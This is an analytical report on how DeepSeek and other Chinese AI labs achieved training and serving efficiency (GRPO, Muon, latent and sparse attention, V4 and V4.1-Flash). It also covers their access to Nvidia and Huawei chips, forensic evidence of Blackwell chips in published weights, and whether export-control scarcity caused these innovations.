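*Rethinking LLM Advancement* rates Llama's performance as comparable to V3's or worse, so V3 got similar results with about an eleventh of the compute. But the comparison favors DeepSeek because Meta had chosen a very large dense model. A lab with more compute would have made much of the same saving if it had used a mixture of experts.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* also mentions doubts about whether DeepSeek's training figures are reliable. As a rough check, V3's figures in the table imply that each chip ran at about 330 trillion FLOP a second, around a third of the H800's rated speed for 16-bit numbers. A competent team can achieve that, so the reported hours are plausible for a model of this size.

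### What the $5.576 million covers

Nearly all of the $5.576 million went on the main stage of V3's final training run.

| Stage of training | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training, which turns the model into a useful assistant | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
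| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

This total leaves out earlier experiments, which can take a lot of compute. For example, to compare 8-bit with 16-bit training, DeepSeek trained the larger test model twice, on about a trillion tokens each time. If that model used 21 billion parameters per token, as the similar DeepSeek-V2 does, the 6 × N × D rule implies that testing this one method at one model size took about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 8 percent of V3's entire training compute.

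The figure also excludes salaries, the cost of serving users, and the cost of the R1-series reasoning model whose outputs DeepSeek used in V3's post-training. DeepSeek based the figure on an assumed rental price, so it doesn't measure the cost of buying 2,048 H800s and building a data centre to house them.

The $5.576 million should be compared only with the cost of other final training runs. At the same $2 an hour, Llama's 30.84 million GPU-hours would cost about $62 million, though H100s would probably rent for more. The billions that American firms spend on data centres are not comparable, because that spending covers hardware for many training runs, for experiments and for serving all of a company's users.

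### Group relative policy optimisation

After the main training, labs often improve a model with reinforcement learning. The model generates answers to problems, each answer receives a reward, and training makes the answers that did better than expected more likely. The usual algorithm also trains a second model, called a critic, to predict the reward. The critic is often as large as the model being trained.

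DeepSeek's group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the critic. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the average reward of the group serves as the expected reward. The advantage of answer i, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where rᵢ is the reward for that answer. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a maths problem and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the steps in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely, with a limit on how far one update can go.

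GRPO saves the memory and computation that a critic model would need. But it requires the model to generate several answers to each question, and Zhao and colleagues identify generating answers as a critical bottleneck in reinforcement learning. If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, their advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing from them. The net saving therefore depends on the size of the group and the difficulty of the problems.

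GRPO can hardly have saved much in V3, because all of post-training took only 0.2 percent of the GPU-hours. It matters more for reasoning models such as R1, whose abilities come largely from reinforcement learning. For V4, DeepSeek used GRPO to train separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them all.

### Moonshot's work on optimisers

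Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, worked on the optimiser, the algorithm that uses each batch of training data to update the model's parameters. The usual optimiser, AdamW, sets the size of the update for each parameter separately. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats each matrix of parameters as a whole. The update to a matrix is often strong in a few directions and weak in many others. Muon makes it about equally strong in every direction, so the model also learns from the weak ones.

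Any matrix of proposed changes can be written as UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the strengths of the different directions. Muon replaces it with approximately UVᵀ, which sets every strength to 1. Computing UVᵀ exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it through repeated matrix multiplication, using ten rounds in V4's version.

Moonshot adapted Muon to large language models by gradually shrinking the parameters during training and by matching the size of Muon's updates to AdamW's. In 2025 the company reported that Muon needed about half of AdamW's training compute to reach the same performance in its scaling tests, a compute-equivalent gain of about 2. Muon also saves memory because it stores one running average for each parameter, while AdamW stores two. However, each update needs a complete matrix, which makes the work harder to divide among chips.

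DeepSeek adopted Muon for most of V4's parameters and reports faster learning and more stable training, but it does not quantify the saving. For its next model, V4.1-Flash, it applied Muon separately to each attention head, one of the parallel units in the attention part of a layer. DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) cites two other Chinese models, GLM-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, as confirmation that this works better.

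### Latent attention and the memory for serving users

Memory becomes especially important once a model is answering users. To write the next token, the attention part of each layer compares the latest token with all earlier ones. It needs two vectors from each earlier token: a key, which helps determine how relevant that token is, and a value, which carries its information. Chips store these vectors in the KV cache to avoid recalculating them every time. The cache grows with every token, and the chip has to read it again for each new one. Chips calculate much faster than they read memory, so the cache often limits how many users they can serve.

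*The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives the size for ordinary attention:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

For each token, Llama 3.1 405B stores a key and a value in each of 8 key-value heads in each of its 126 layers. Each key or value consists of 128 numbers of 2 bytes each, so a token takes up 2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 516,096 bytes, or about 516 kilobytes. Llama already saves memory by sharing each set of keys and values among several attention heads.

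V3 uses multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in V2. A learned matrix compresses the information for all the keys and values into one "latent" vector of 512 numbers. The cache stores this vector and another 64 numbers that record the token's position. Other learned matrices reconstruct each head's keys and values when the model needs them. This takes some additional arithmetic, but the cache holds only 576 numbers per token in each layer. At 2 bytes per number, the total over 61 layers is about 70 kilobytes per token.

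V3's cache is therefore about 7.3 times smaller than Llama's. For a conversation of 128,000 tokens, V3 needs about 9 of the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100, and Llama needs about 66. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) gives a ratio of 57, but it compares V3 with a version of attention in which no heads share keys and values. Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mixtral no longer used that version.

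V3 also generates text faster by using a small additional module to predict the token after next, which the main model checks during its normal work. Zhao and colleagues report that 80 to 90 percent of these predictions are right, which makes generation 1.8 times as fast. The gain is mainly in speed for each user, and the total number of tokens the system can produce falls slightly.

### Sparse attention in V3.2 and V4

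Latent attention makes each entry in the cache smaller, but the model still stores an entry for every token and reads all of them, which takes a great deal of arithmetic for a document of a million tokens. V3.2 introduced DeepSeek Sparse Attention, in which a small component called the indexer uses little compute to score all the earlier tokens, and full attention then reads only those with the highest scores. This reduces arithmetic and memory traffic, but the cache is no smaller, because any earlier token may be selected later.

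V4 also shrinks the cache by merging tokens. It alternates between two kinds of layer:

- In *compressed sparse attention*, the model merges every 4 tokens into one entry, using learned weights. An indexer then picks the most relevant entries.
- In *heavily compressed attention*, it merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries.

Suppose the larger model, V4-Pro, has processed a million tokens. A layer of compressed sparse attention stores 250,000 entries and reads 1,024 of them. Its indexer still has to score all 250,000, but uses 4-bit numbers. A layer of heavily compressed attention stores about 7,800 entries and reads them all. Both kinds of layer also read the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, since recent text tends to matter most.

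At this length, DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro needs 27 percent of the arithmetic V3.2 uses to produce a token and 10 percent of the cache. For the smaller V4-Flash, it estimates 10 percent and 7 percent. The arithmetic estimates convert 4-bit and 16-bit operations into equivalent 8-bit ones. Long texts are the most favourable case, because attention accounts for much less of the work when texts are short.

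V4 also stores the parameters of most experts as 4-bit numbers. This saves memory but does not yet save time, because current chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit number no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek thinks future chips could do the 4-bit by 8-bit multiplication a third more efficiently.

The 6 × N × D rule approximates the training compute for each generation, but it leaves out the attention calculation itself, which takes considerable compute for long texts.

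| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Before post-training, V4-Flash scored higher than V3.2 on 17 of the 24 benchmarks in DeepSeek's comparison, though it did worse on some mathematics and coding tests. Its training used about a quarter less compute than that of V3, the model V3.2 builds on, but more than twice as much text. DeepSeek credits better data and training methods as well as the new architecture, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

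V4-Pro used about three times as much training compute as V3. Like the American companies that Amodei describes, DeepSeek used its greater efficiency to build a better model and also made the training run larger.

### V4.1-Flash

DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash in September 2026 and designed it mainly for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools. Agents read far more than they write, because every web page or file they open becomes part of the input. Serving them is expensive because the model has to process all that text and the chips have to store the resulting cache.

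To reduce the computation needed to read input, DeepSeek split V4.1-Flash's 40 layers into two halves. In an ordinary transformer, each layer computes keys and values from the output of the layer before it, so every input token must pass through all the layers. In V4.1-Flash, the upper 20 layers take their long-range keys and values from the output of layer 20, so most of the input passes through only the lower half. The model uses 8 billion parameters per token when reading and 16 billion when writing, and the design cuts the computation for reading by nearly half.

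The cache shrinks because layers share it. Only four layers create long-range entries, and the others reuse them. Three of the four create one entry for every two tokens, and the fourth creates one for every token, for a total of 2.5 entries per token. Each entry takes up 356 bytes and consists of 512 numbers at 4 bits each, a shorter vector for the indexer and some scaling factors. Multiplying 356 by 2.5 gives 890 bytes per token, the figure DeepSeek reports.

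V4.1-Flash's cache is about a quarter the size of V4-Flash's and a seventy-ninth the size of V3's. For a million tokens, it takes up 0.9 gigabytes, while V3's design would need 70 and Llama's 516. These figures exclude the small uncompressed cache for the latest 128 tokens.

Providers also keep caches on disk so that the model doesn't have to reread a whole conversation when a user returns to it. V4.1-Flash needs an eighth as much of this storage as V4-Flash, partly because the system no longer keeps the uncompressed recent entries on disk. If those entries are missing, it approximates them from the last 128 tokens alone. An exact calculation would have to go back another 128 tokens for each layer. DeepSeek found that the approximation barely affects the quality of answers.

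According to DeepSeek, V4.1-Flash performs about as well as V4-Pro before post-training, with a third of the parameters and less than half of the training compute. The parameter count excludes 196 billion parameters in lookup tables, which store information about short sequences of tokens. The tables require very little arithmetic but still take up memory. DeepSeek attributes part of the improvement to better training data. The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* noted at the time of the release that nobody had independently verified the benchmark results.

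DeepSeek moved all V4-Pro requests to the new model within days. It cut its prices from September 10, saying the model let it serve more users at a lower cost. It charges half as much outside peak hours, which encourages customers to use chips that would otherwise be idle.

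## How short of compute were these labs, and what else filled the gap?

Anyone who overestimates a lab's shortage will also overestimate how much it improved efficiency in response. In the earlier example, a lab with 25 units of hardware left reached 112.5 units of effective compute, which implied an efficiency of 4.5. If that lab had also rented 12.5 units abroad without disclosing it, its efficiency would be 3, which is the usual progress, and the shortage would have caused no additional gain.

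This mistake is fairly easy to avoid for DeepSeek's final training runs, because anyone can calculate their FLOP from the company's technical reports. It is much harder to find out how many chips DeepSeek owns or rents, and how many it uses for experiments.

### Chips bought legally

DeepSeek started with a large stockpile. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, owned more than 10,000 Nvidia A100s by mid-2022, before the first export controls, according to a Financial Times report that CSIS cites. Only four other Chinese companies, all big technology firms, had that many. Nvidia could then legally sell the A800 and H800 to China for a year. Its Chinese sales in those twelve months exceeded $9 billion, though this includes some chips that few people use for AI. The two chips performed nearly as well as the banned chips they replaced, so there was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling.

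The best-known estimate of DeepSeek's holdings in early 2025, from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, is 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips (10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 of the weaker H20s) plus the 10,000 A100s. SemiAnalysis put the cost of the servers at $1.63 billion. It relied on anonymous industry sources, so outsiders can't check the figures. If the figures are right, V3's final run on 2,048 chips used about 4 percent of DeepSeek's Hopper chips, and DeepSeek had H100s, which were never legal in China. CSIS points out that DeepSeek would have a reason to hide this, although V3's design suggests that DeepSeek did train it on H800s.

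The legal supply of chips then shrank. After Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Chinese authorities told companies not to buy the chip and Nvidia never sold any, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over*. But the older chips kept much of their usefulness. The think tank IFP (2025) found that 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters still relied mainly on Hopper chips in December 2025.

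### Rented and smuggled chips

Chinese labs also rent chips abroad, especially in Malaysia. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* reports Epoch AI's estimate that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025, though an unknown share of these served customers from other countries. Huxiu's investment analysis *政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾？* (2026) cites industry research that about 70 percent of the main training of Moonshot's Kimi models runs on rented GB200 and GB300 chips overseas, and most of the rest on Nvidia chips inside China. The GB200 and GB300 belong to Blackwell, the generation after Hopper.

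Such rental seems to have been legal until recently. In mid-November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* reported that, as far as it could tell, Chinese companies were free to rent Blackwell chips abroad. The new American rule on remote access took effect a few days later.

Smuggling is harder to measure, and the estimates differ enormously. Wu and Olcott (2025), in *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, found that at least $1 billion of advanced Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the Trump administration tightened controls. They drew on dozens of sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals. At the $70,000 per installed chip discussed below, $1 billion would be about 14,000 Blackwells.

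Epoch AI used trade statistics instead. According to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*, it found them consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled through Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025. Fernholz attributes a much larger estimate to Epoch AI, that about two million advanced chips entered China in 2024 and 2025 through schemes to hide their destination. Even at $10,000 each, those chips would have cost $20 billion. This estimate covers more routes and a longer period, but the difference is large enough to warrant caution about the higher figure.

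Nvidia disputes that the black market in its AI chips is a serious problem. DIGITIMES reports that the company told journalists it supports only officially licensed products, but did not directly address the size of the black market. Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, said there was no concrete evidence that anyone was reselling the chips.

### Traces of Blackwell chips in published models

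In November 2026 Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, published *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. The paper examines the weights, or parameters, of publicly downloadable models and finds traces of Blackwell chips in six that Chinese labs have released since April 2026.

The method works because software fills a model's parameters with random numbers before training begins. These numbers come from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, called the seed. A chip divides this work among threads, with 2,048 for each processor core. Hopper chips have 132 cores, the Blackwell B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152, so a Hopper chip uses 270,336 threads and a B200 uses 303,104. The same seed therefore puts the same numbers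 in different places on chips with different numbers of cores.

Training changes nearly all these numbers, but some survive, such as those for words and symbols that never appeared in the training text. DePue's group tried about 6 trillion combinations of seed and chip layout to see which reproduced the remaining ones. With that many attempts, the best match by chance should be about 8 standard deviations above the average. The best matches for the six models were between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it.

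*В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that the group also tested the method on real chips. A B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash bit for bit. Another 16 rows matched closely, and training had partly altered the other 8. An H100 reproduced none of the rows. For the older V3, an H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed. The method also gave the right answer for each of 24 other models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

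The table shows the group's estimates of how many chips each training run needed. It covers five runs because the sixth model, Kimi K3.1-Pro, has the same seed as K3 and may be K3 with more training.

| Model | Released | Lab's previous Hopper model | Blackwell chips, best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | V3 | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | V3 | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 |
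| MiniMax-M3 | June 2026 | M2.7 | 500–600 | 200–2,000 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | July 2026 | K2.5 | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 |
| Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash | October 2026 | Ling-3.0-flash | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 |

These numbers are much less certain than the traces. The group estimated the compute for each run from the model's size and training text, then assumed that the chips ran at 35 percent of their rated speed for two to three months (less for V4-Flash). The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. But the best estimates in the table add up to between 6,600 and 9,250 chips, while Barik's *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI* cites a total of about 12,000 from the same study, so the figures seem to have changed between versions. The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell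 Chips* (2026) reports that the researchers are not confident in the estimates. For the cost, the group used $70,000 per chip, a price from a Wall Street Journal report about 36,000 Blackwells in Malaysia for the Chinese company ByteDance. At that price, the five clusters together would cost more than half a billion dollars.

The traces show only which kind of chip set the initial values. A lab could set them on one machine and train the model on others, so Unemployment Labs says its evidence supports, but doesn't prove, the inference that Blackwell chips did the training. The inference seems reasonable, since the cluster that will train a model can normally set its initial values in very little time. The method can't show where the chips were, who owned them or whether anyone broke the law. It also can't distinguish an H800 from an H100, so it can't show whether DeepSeek used banned chips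 for V3.

Another possible explanation the group found is that someone configured AMD's MI300X, which is also restricted, to have 148 or 152 active cores. The group used further numerical details to rule this out for V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for the other five models.

Independent checks are incomplete. According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026), DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic verified the results, but he doesn't name them, and both companies compete with the labs in question. As of mid-November, the public code included data for five sets of weights, but not for V4-Pro or K3.1-Pro, and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. The Vanguard USA found no comment from the four Chinese companies in the sources it reviewed.

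American officials had made similar accusations earlier. In February a senior official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, according to TBPN Digest's *Deepseek's next model reportedly trained on banned Nvidia Blackwell GPUs* (2026). In July the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of obtaining GB300 servers and using more of them in Thailand. Neither official gave technical evidence, so the forensic study adds considerably to their accusations.

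Still, the newest models the study could analyze from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all showed traces of Hopper chips, so the study doesn't suggest that every Chinese lab has Blackwell chips.

### Borrowing compute through distillation

A lab can also benefit from another company's compute through distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Suppose a lab buys 10 billion tokens of worked solutions from a rival's model at an invented price of $10 per million tokens, or $100,000. Training a model with V3's 37 billion active parameters on them takes 6 × 37 billion × 10 billion, or about 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is less than a thousandth of V3's training compute. The rival may have used vast amounts of compute in reinforcement learning to find out which ways of solving problems work, and the buyer gets part of the result for little money or compute.

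Labs routinely distil their own models, as DeepSeek did when it used outputs from an R1-series model to train V3, but copying from competitors is controversial. A report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigates competition with China, lists the extraction of advanced AI capabilities alongside smuggling and overseas cloud rental. TBPN Digest cites analysts who go further and argue that Chinese labs have closed the gap by copying the outputs of American models, without independent breakthroughs.

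This is too sweeping, because distillation can't explain why V3's cache is a seventh the size of Llama's or why V3 needs so little arithmetic per token. Both follow from V3's architecture. Distillation could explain some of a model's test scores, however, and if it does, any estimate of efficiency that compares scores with training compute will be too high.

Distillation has become harder because American labs now often hide their models' chains of thought, the written reasoning that precedes an answer and is especially useful as training material. Huxiu reports a view in the Chinese industry that such measures have slowed Chinese labs and increased their lag behind the leading foreign models from about three months, after Kimi K3, to between six and twelve. If so, distillation had been contributing a lot. But this is the opinion of unnamed people, and the leading foreign models also grew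 to between 5 and 10 trillion parameters, which could have widened the gap on its own.

### Signs of real shortage

Chinese labs clearly had more compute than the export rules would suggest, but DeepSeek has still had serious difficulty recently. It released V3 in December 2024 and did not release V4 until sixteen months later. Hindustan Times' *Why DeepSeek's new model has been met with a shrug* (2026) takes the gap as a hint that V4 needed a lot of compute. However, the final training run can't explain most of that gap. At the rate V3 achieved on each H800, V4-Pro's 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 8.2 million GPU-hours. That is 167 days on V3's 2,048 chips, or 34 days on 10,000 H800s if the larger cluster worked as efficiently.

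A more likely cause is trouble with Huawei's Ascend chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use them after R1's success. Finansavisen's *Financial Times* (2025) summarises the account, which came from three people with knowledge of the matter. DeepSeek had planned to launch its R2 model in May, but persistent technical problems held up training on Ascend. Huawei sent a team of engineers, but they still couldn't complete a successful training run. DeepSeek then went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference. One source also blamed slow data labelling.

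Insiders later told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that DeepSeek had a serious training failure in mid-2025, when it was adapting its software to new chips and its staff disagreed about how to proceed. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026), which translates parts of the account, says the pressure to prove that Chinese chips work probably led to the failure and delayed V4 by months. 36Kr's sources also said that DeepSeek had postponed training a model that generates images and other media, mainly because the company was short of computing power and cash.

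These are good signs of a shortage, but they don't show that export controls alone caused it. Beijing's preference for Huawei chips created some of the difficulty. DeepSeek also lost important researchers to Tencent, ByteDance and other firms, and it had earned little money because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, was not interested in building products. A richer lab could have rented more chips abroad, as Moonshot apparently did.

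DeepSeek could have obtained thousands of banned chips and still have far fewer than it wanted. In May 2026 Liang estimated that training a model as good as OpenAI's best would take about 50,000 GB300s, according to World Journal's *DeepSeek最新訓練模型晶片 押注華為* (2026). That is at least twenty times the best estimate for V4-Pro.

### Which chips trained V4?

Reports on V4's training seem to contradict each other. ChinaTalk and the Hindustan Times say DeepSeek trained it on Nvidia chips, and the forensic study points to Blackwell chips in particular. But Cunningham (2026) notes in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that, according to Reuters, DeepSeek did some of the training on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei didn't specify which stage its statement referred to.

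Most of the conflict disappears if "training" refers to different stages. The main training on trillions of tokens, called pretraining, takes by far the most compute and requires constant coordination among chips. Post-training is easier to split up, since much of it consists of generating and scoring answers on separate copies of the model. *華為工程師據報入駐DeepSeek，合作從軟件適配深入到芯片設計* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency etnet, says DeepSeek has already used Huawei chips for post-training and for serving users. DeepSeek therefore most likely pretrained V4 on Nvidia chips and used Huawei's Ascend chips for some later work. No public evidence shows that V4 was pretrained on Ascend, and the traces in its weights suggest that it wasn't.

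A later Huawei experiment has added to the confusion. In June the Shenzhen government said that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips had been used to post-train DeepSeek's full 1.6-trillion-parameter model. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, attributes the work to a team led by Huawei. The team did this after DeepSeek released V4, so it isn't evidence of how DeepSeek trained the original.

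### Huawei's chips as a replacement

How well Huawei's Ascend chips can fill the gap depends on whether they are used for inference or training. In a leaked transcript of a July investor meeting, Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he considered equal to 4,000 Nvidia Blackwells. Cunningham modelled the chips' performance and found this four-to-one ratio reasonable for inference, where memory speed often matters most. For training, he estimates that one GB300 does the work of eight to ten Ascends, so the 16,000 chips would equal only 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s.

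DeepSeek has since improved its inference software considerably. Tecnoandroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* reports that by December a 950DT, one of Huawei's newest chips, could generate text about 30 percent as fast as a GB200 and read input about a third as fast. The gap in pretraining remained.

Large-scale pretraining on Chinese chips appears possible. The delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators, and Unemployment Labs found no Nvidia traces in the model's weights. Cunningham estimates that the run took about 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly the same as V4-Pro, and about 1.7 million accelerator-days. The forensic study's best estimates for V4-Pro range from roughly 120,000 to 225,000 Blackwell-days. If these estimates are right, Meituan used about eight to fourteen times as many chip-days for nearly the same amount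 of arithmetic. Both chip-day estimates depend on assumptions about how busy the chips were, and Meituan hasn't published the length of its run. LongCat-2.0 also performs below the leading models.

DeepSeek now wants to do the same with a more ambitious model, V5. It plans to start pretraining on the 950DT as early as the end of 2026, and *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) reports that the chip will be the main training hardware for the model. Tests are still under way, according to etnet, and the date could change. Liang has described domestic chips as one of the company's biggest bets and one that must succeed, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training* (2026).

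Shan and Patel (2026), in the SemiAnalysis article *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, explain what each company gains from working with the other. DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs", while Huawei has no leading AI lab of its own to prove that its chips work. On September 30 DeepSeek published versions of its main software tools for Huawei's Ascend chips. Shan and Patel consider Huawei's software already mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI is more sceptical in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, describing the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. It expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

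Huxiu's technical figures show the hardware problems DeepSeek has to overcome. A 950DT has about 22 percent of a B200's speed at 8-bit arithmetic and half its memory bandwidth, but slightly faster links to other chips. In DeepSeek's own tests, the speed at which chips combine results from different experts fell by about 20 percent when the group grew from 8 chips to 128. Larger clusters also break down more often. Huawei claims an average of 300 hours between failures in a cluster of 1,000 chips, which implies one about every 19 hours in a cluster of 16,000.

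Supply may be the harder limit. Bloomberg reported in September that DeepSeek planned to buy at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, and Gerke's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* says they were for serving users. Huxiu cites research that this purchase would take about 40 percent of a year's production, which implies an annual output of around 400,000. Matching OpenAI's best model would take 200,000 Ascends by Liang's ratio of four to one, or 400,000 to 500,000 by Cunningham's ratio for training. The second estimate equals or exceeds Huawei's implied annual output of the chip.

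## Did scarcity cause these innovations?

DeepSeek could not get as many chips as it wanted, and it developed methods that use fewer of them. Many observers think the shortage led to these methods. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California quoted by CSIS, called China's efficiency "a direct response" to the American restrictions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, considered the efficiency a likely side effect of those restrictions.

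Evidence besides timing supports the argument that scarcity caused these innovations. DeepSeek's founder has said that he could not buy the chips he wanted. DeepSeek's engineers also wrote software to work around the H800's weaknesses, which seems like wasted effort for anyone with better chips. After the US government cut off Chinese importers from certain American goods in 2007, the affected firms patented more than comparable firms did, so export controls have probably spurred innovation before.

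The Internet Governance Project, a research group, cites an unnamed researcher who has worked in both American and Chinese labs and describes different habits in each. He says American labs have plenty of chips and concentrate on building larger models, while Chinese labs have reorganised their work around getting the most from each chip. The group's main example is DeepSeek-OCR, a model from October 2025 that stores pages of text as compressed images. It recovers the text with 97 percent accuracy using a tenth of the usual number of tokens, and with about 60 percent accuracy using a twentieth. But any lab that handles long documents would like to use fewer tokens, so the example is weak evidence of a response to shortage.

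The main objection is that American and Chinese labs were already improving efficiency and already had a large financial reason to do so, which is why CSIS finds it strange to credit the export controls. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, reports that the compute needed for a given result has halved about every eight months for twelve years, a 262,000-fold reduction. The cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, because hardware got cheaper and methods improved. That drop came before the United States restricted AI chips as a class.

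Lin and Heim add that if a lack of compute led to better innovation, poorly equipped start-ups would lead the field. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) similarly argues that nobody thinks Meta or OpenAI would be better off without nine tenths of their computing resources. These are good arguments against the view that scarcity helps a lab on balance. But they don't show that scarcity has no effect on efficiency, because a lab can become more efficient and still fall behind, and start-ups lack money and staff as well as chips.

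The critics agree that the shortage influenced what DeepSeek worked on. The Foundation grants that the controls forced DeepSeek to look for tricks to make the most of its hardware, and CSIS accepts that DeepSeek worked on efficiency because it was the most attractive research path open to it. The two sides disagree about whether DeepSeek became more efficient than it would have been with all the chips it wanted.

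### Was V3 on trend?

Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave the best-known answer in an essay of January 2025. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working* quotes him calling DeepSeek's V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". He said V3 came close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (Willison, 2025) reproduces a passage in which he explains that the field constantly produces large and small ideas for making models more efficient. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and had already argued for stricter export controls, so he had an interest in the matter.

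His claim can be roughly checked. In a LessWrong forum discussion of the essay, titled *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, readers quote him as saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading American model of mid-2024, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If that means $20 million to $40 million, V3's final run was 3.6 to 7.2 times cheaper. At the threefold annual improvement that Epoch AI estimates, 7 to 10 months of progress would make a model 1.9 to 2.5 times cheaper. Amodei's essay assumes a fourfold annual improvement and allows another factor of 2 because V3 was the weaker model. With that allowance, Epoch AI's rate would make a model 3.8 to 5 times cheaper.

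Depending on which of these figures is used, V3 was anywhere from slightly behind the trend to almost four times ahead of it. Amodei may well be right, but the trend is too imprecise to rule out a twofold gain from scarcity. The result also depends heavily on the factor of 2 for V3's lower quality, which is a personal judgement.

### Timing

If shortages caused the methods, the methods should come after the rules that created the shortages. The table compares the dates of the main rule changes with the dates DeepSeek published its methods. DeepSeek will have started work on each method months before publishing it.

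| Date | Change in the rules | Method DeepSeek published |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Ban on A100 and H100; A800 and H800 stay legal | None (DeepSeek founded in 2023) |
| October 2023 | Ban on A800 and H800 | None |
| January–February 2024 | None | Small experts; GRPO |
| May 2024 | None | Latent attention, in V2 |
| December 2024 | Limits on memory chips and chipmaking tools | 8-bit training and DualPipe, in V3 |
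| February 2025 | None | First version of sparse attention |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | None |
| September 2025 | None (H20 sales allowed again since July) | Sparse attention in V3.2 |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | None |
| April 2026 | None | Compressed attention, in V4 |
| September 2026 | None | Shared cache, in V4.1-Flash |

The dates in the table don't show whether scarcity caused these methods. Every method came after the first ban, but DeepSeek did not exist before then, so there is no earlier period that would show how efficient the lab was without controls.

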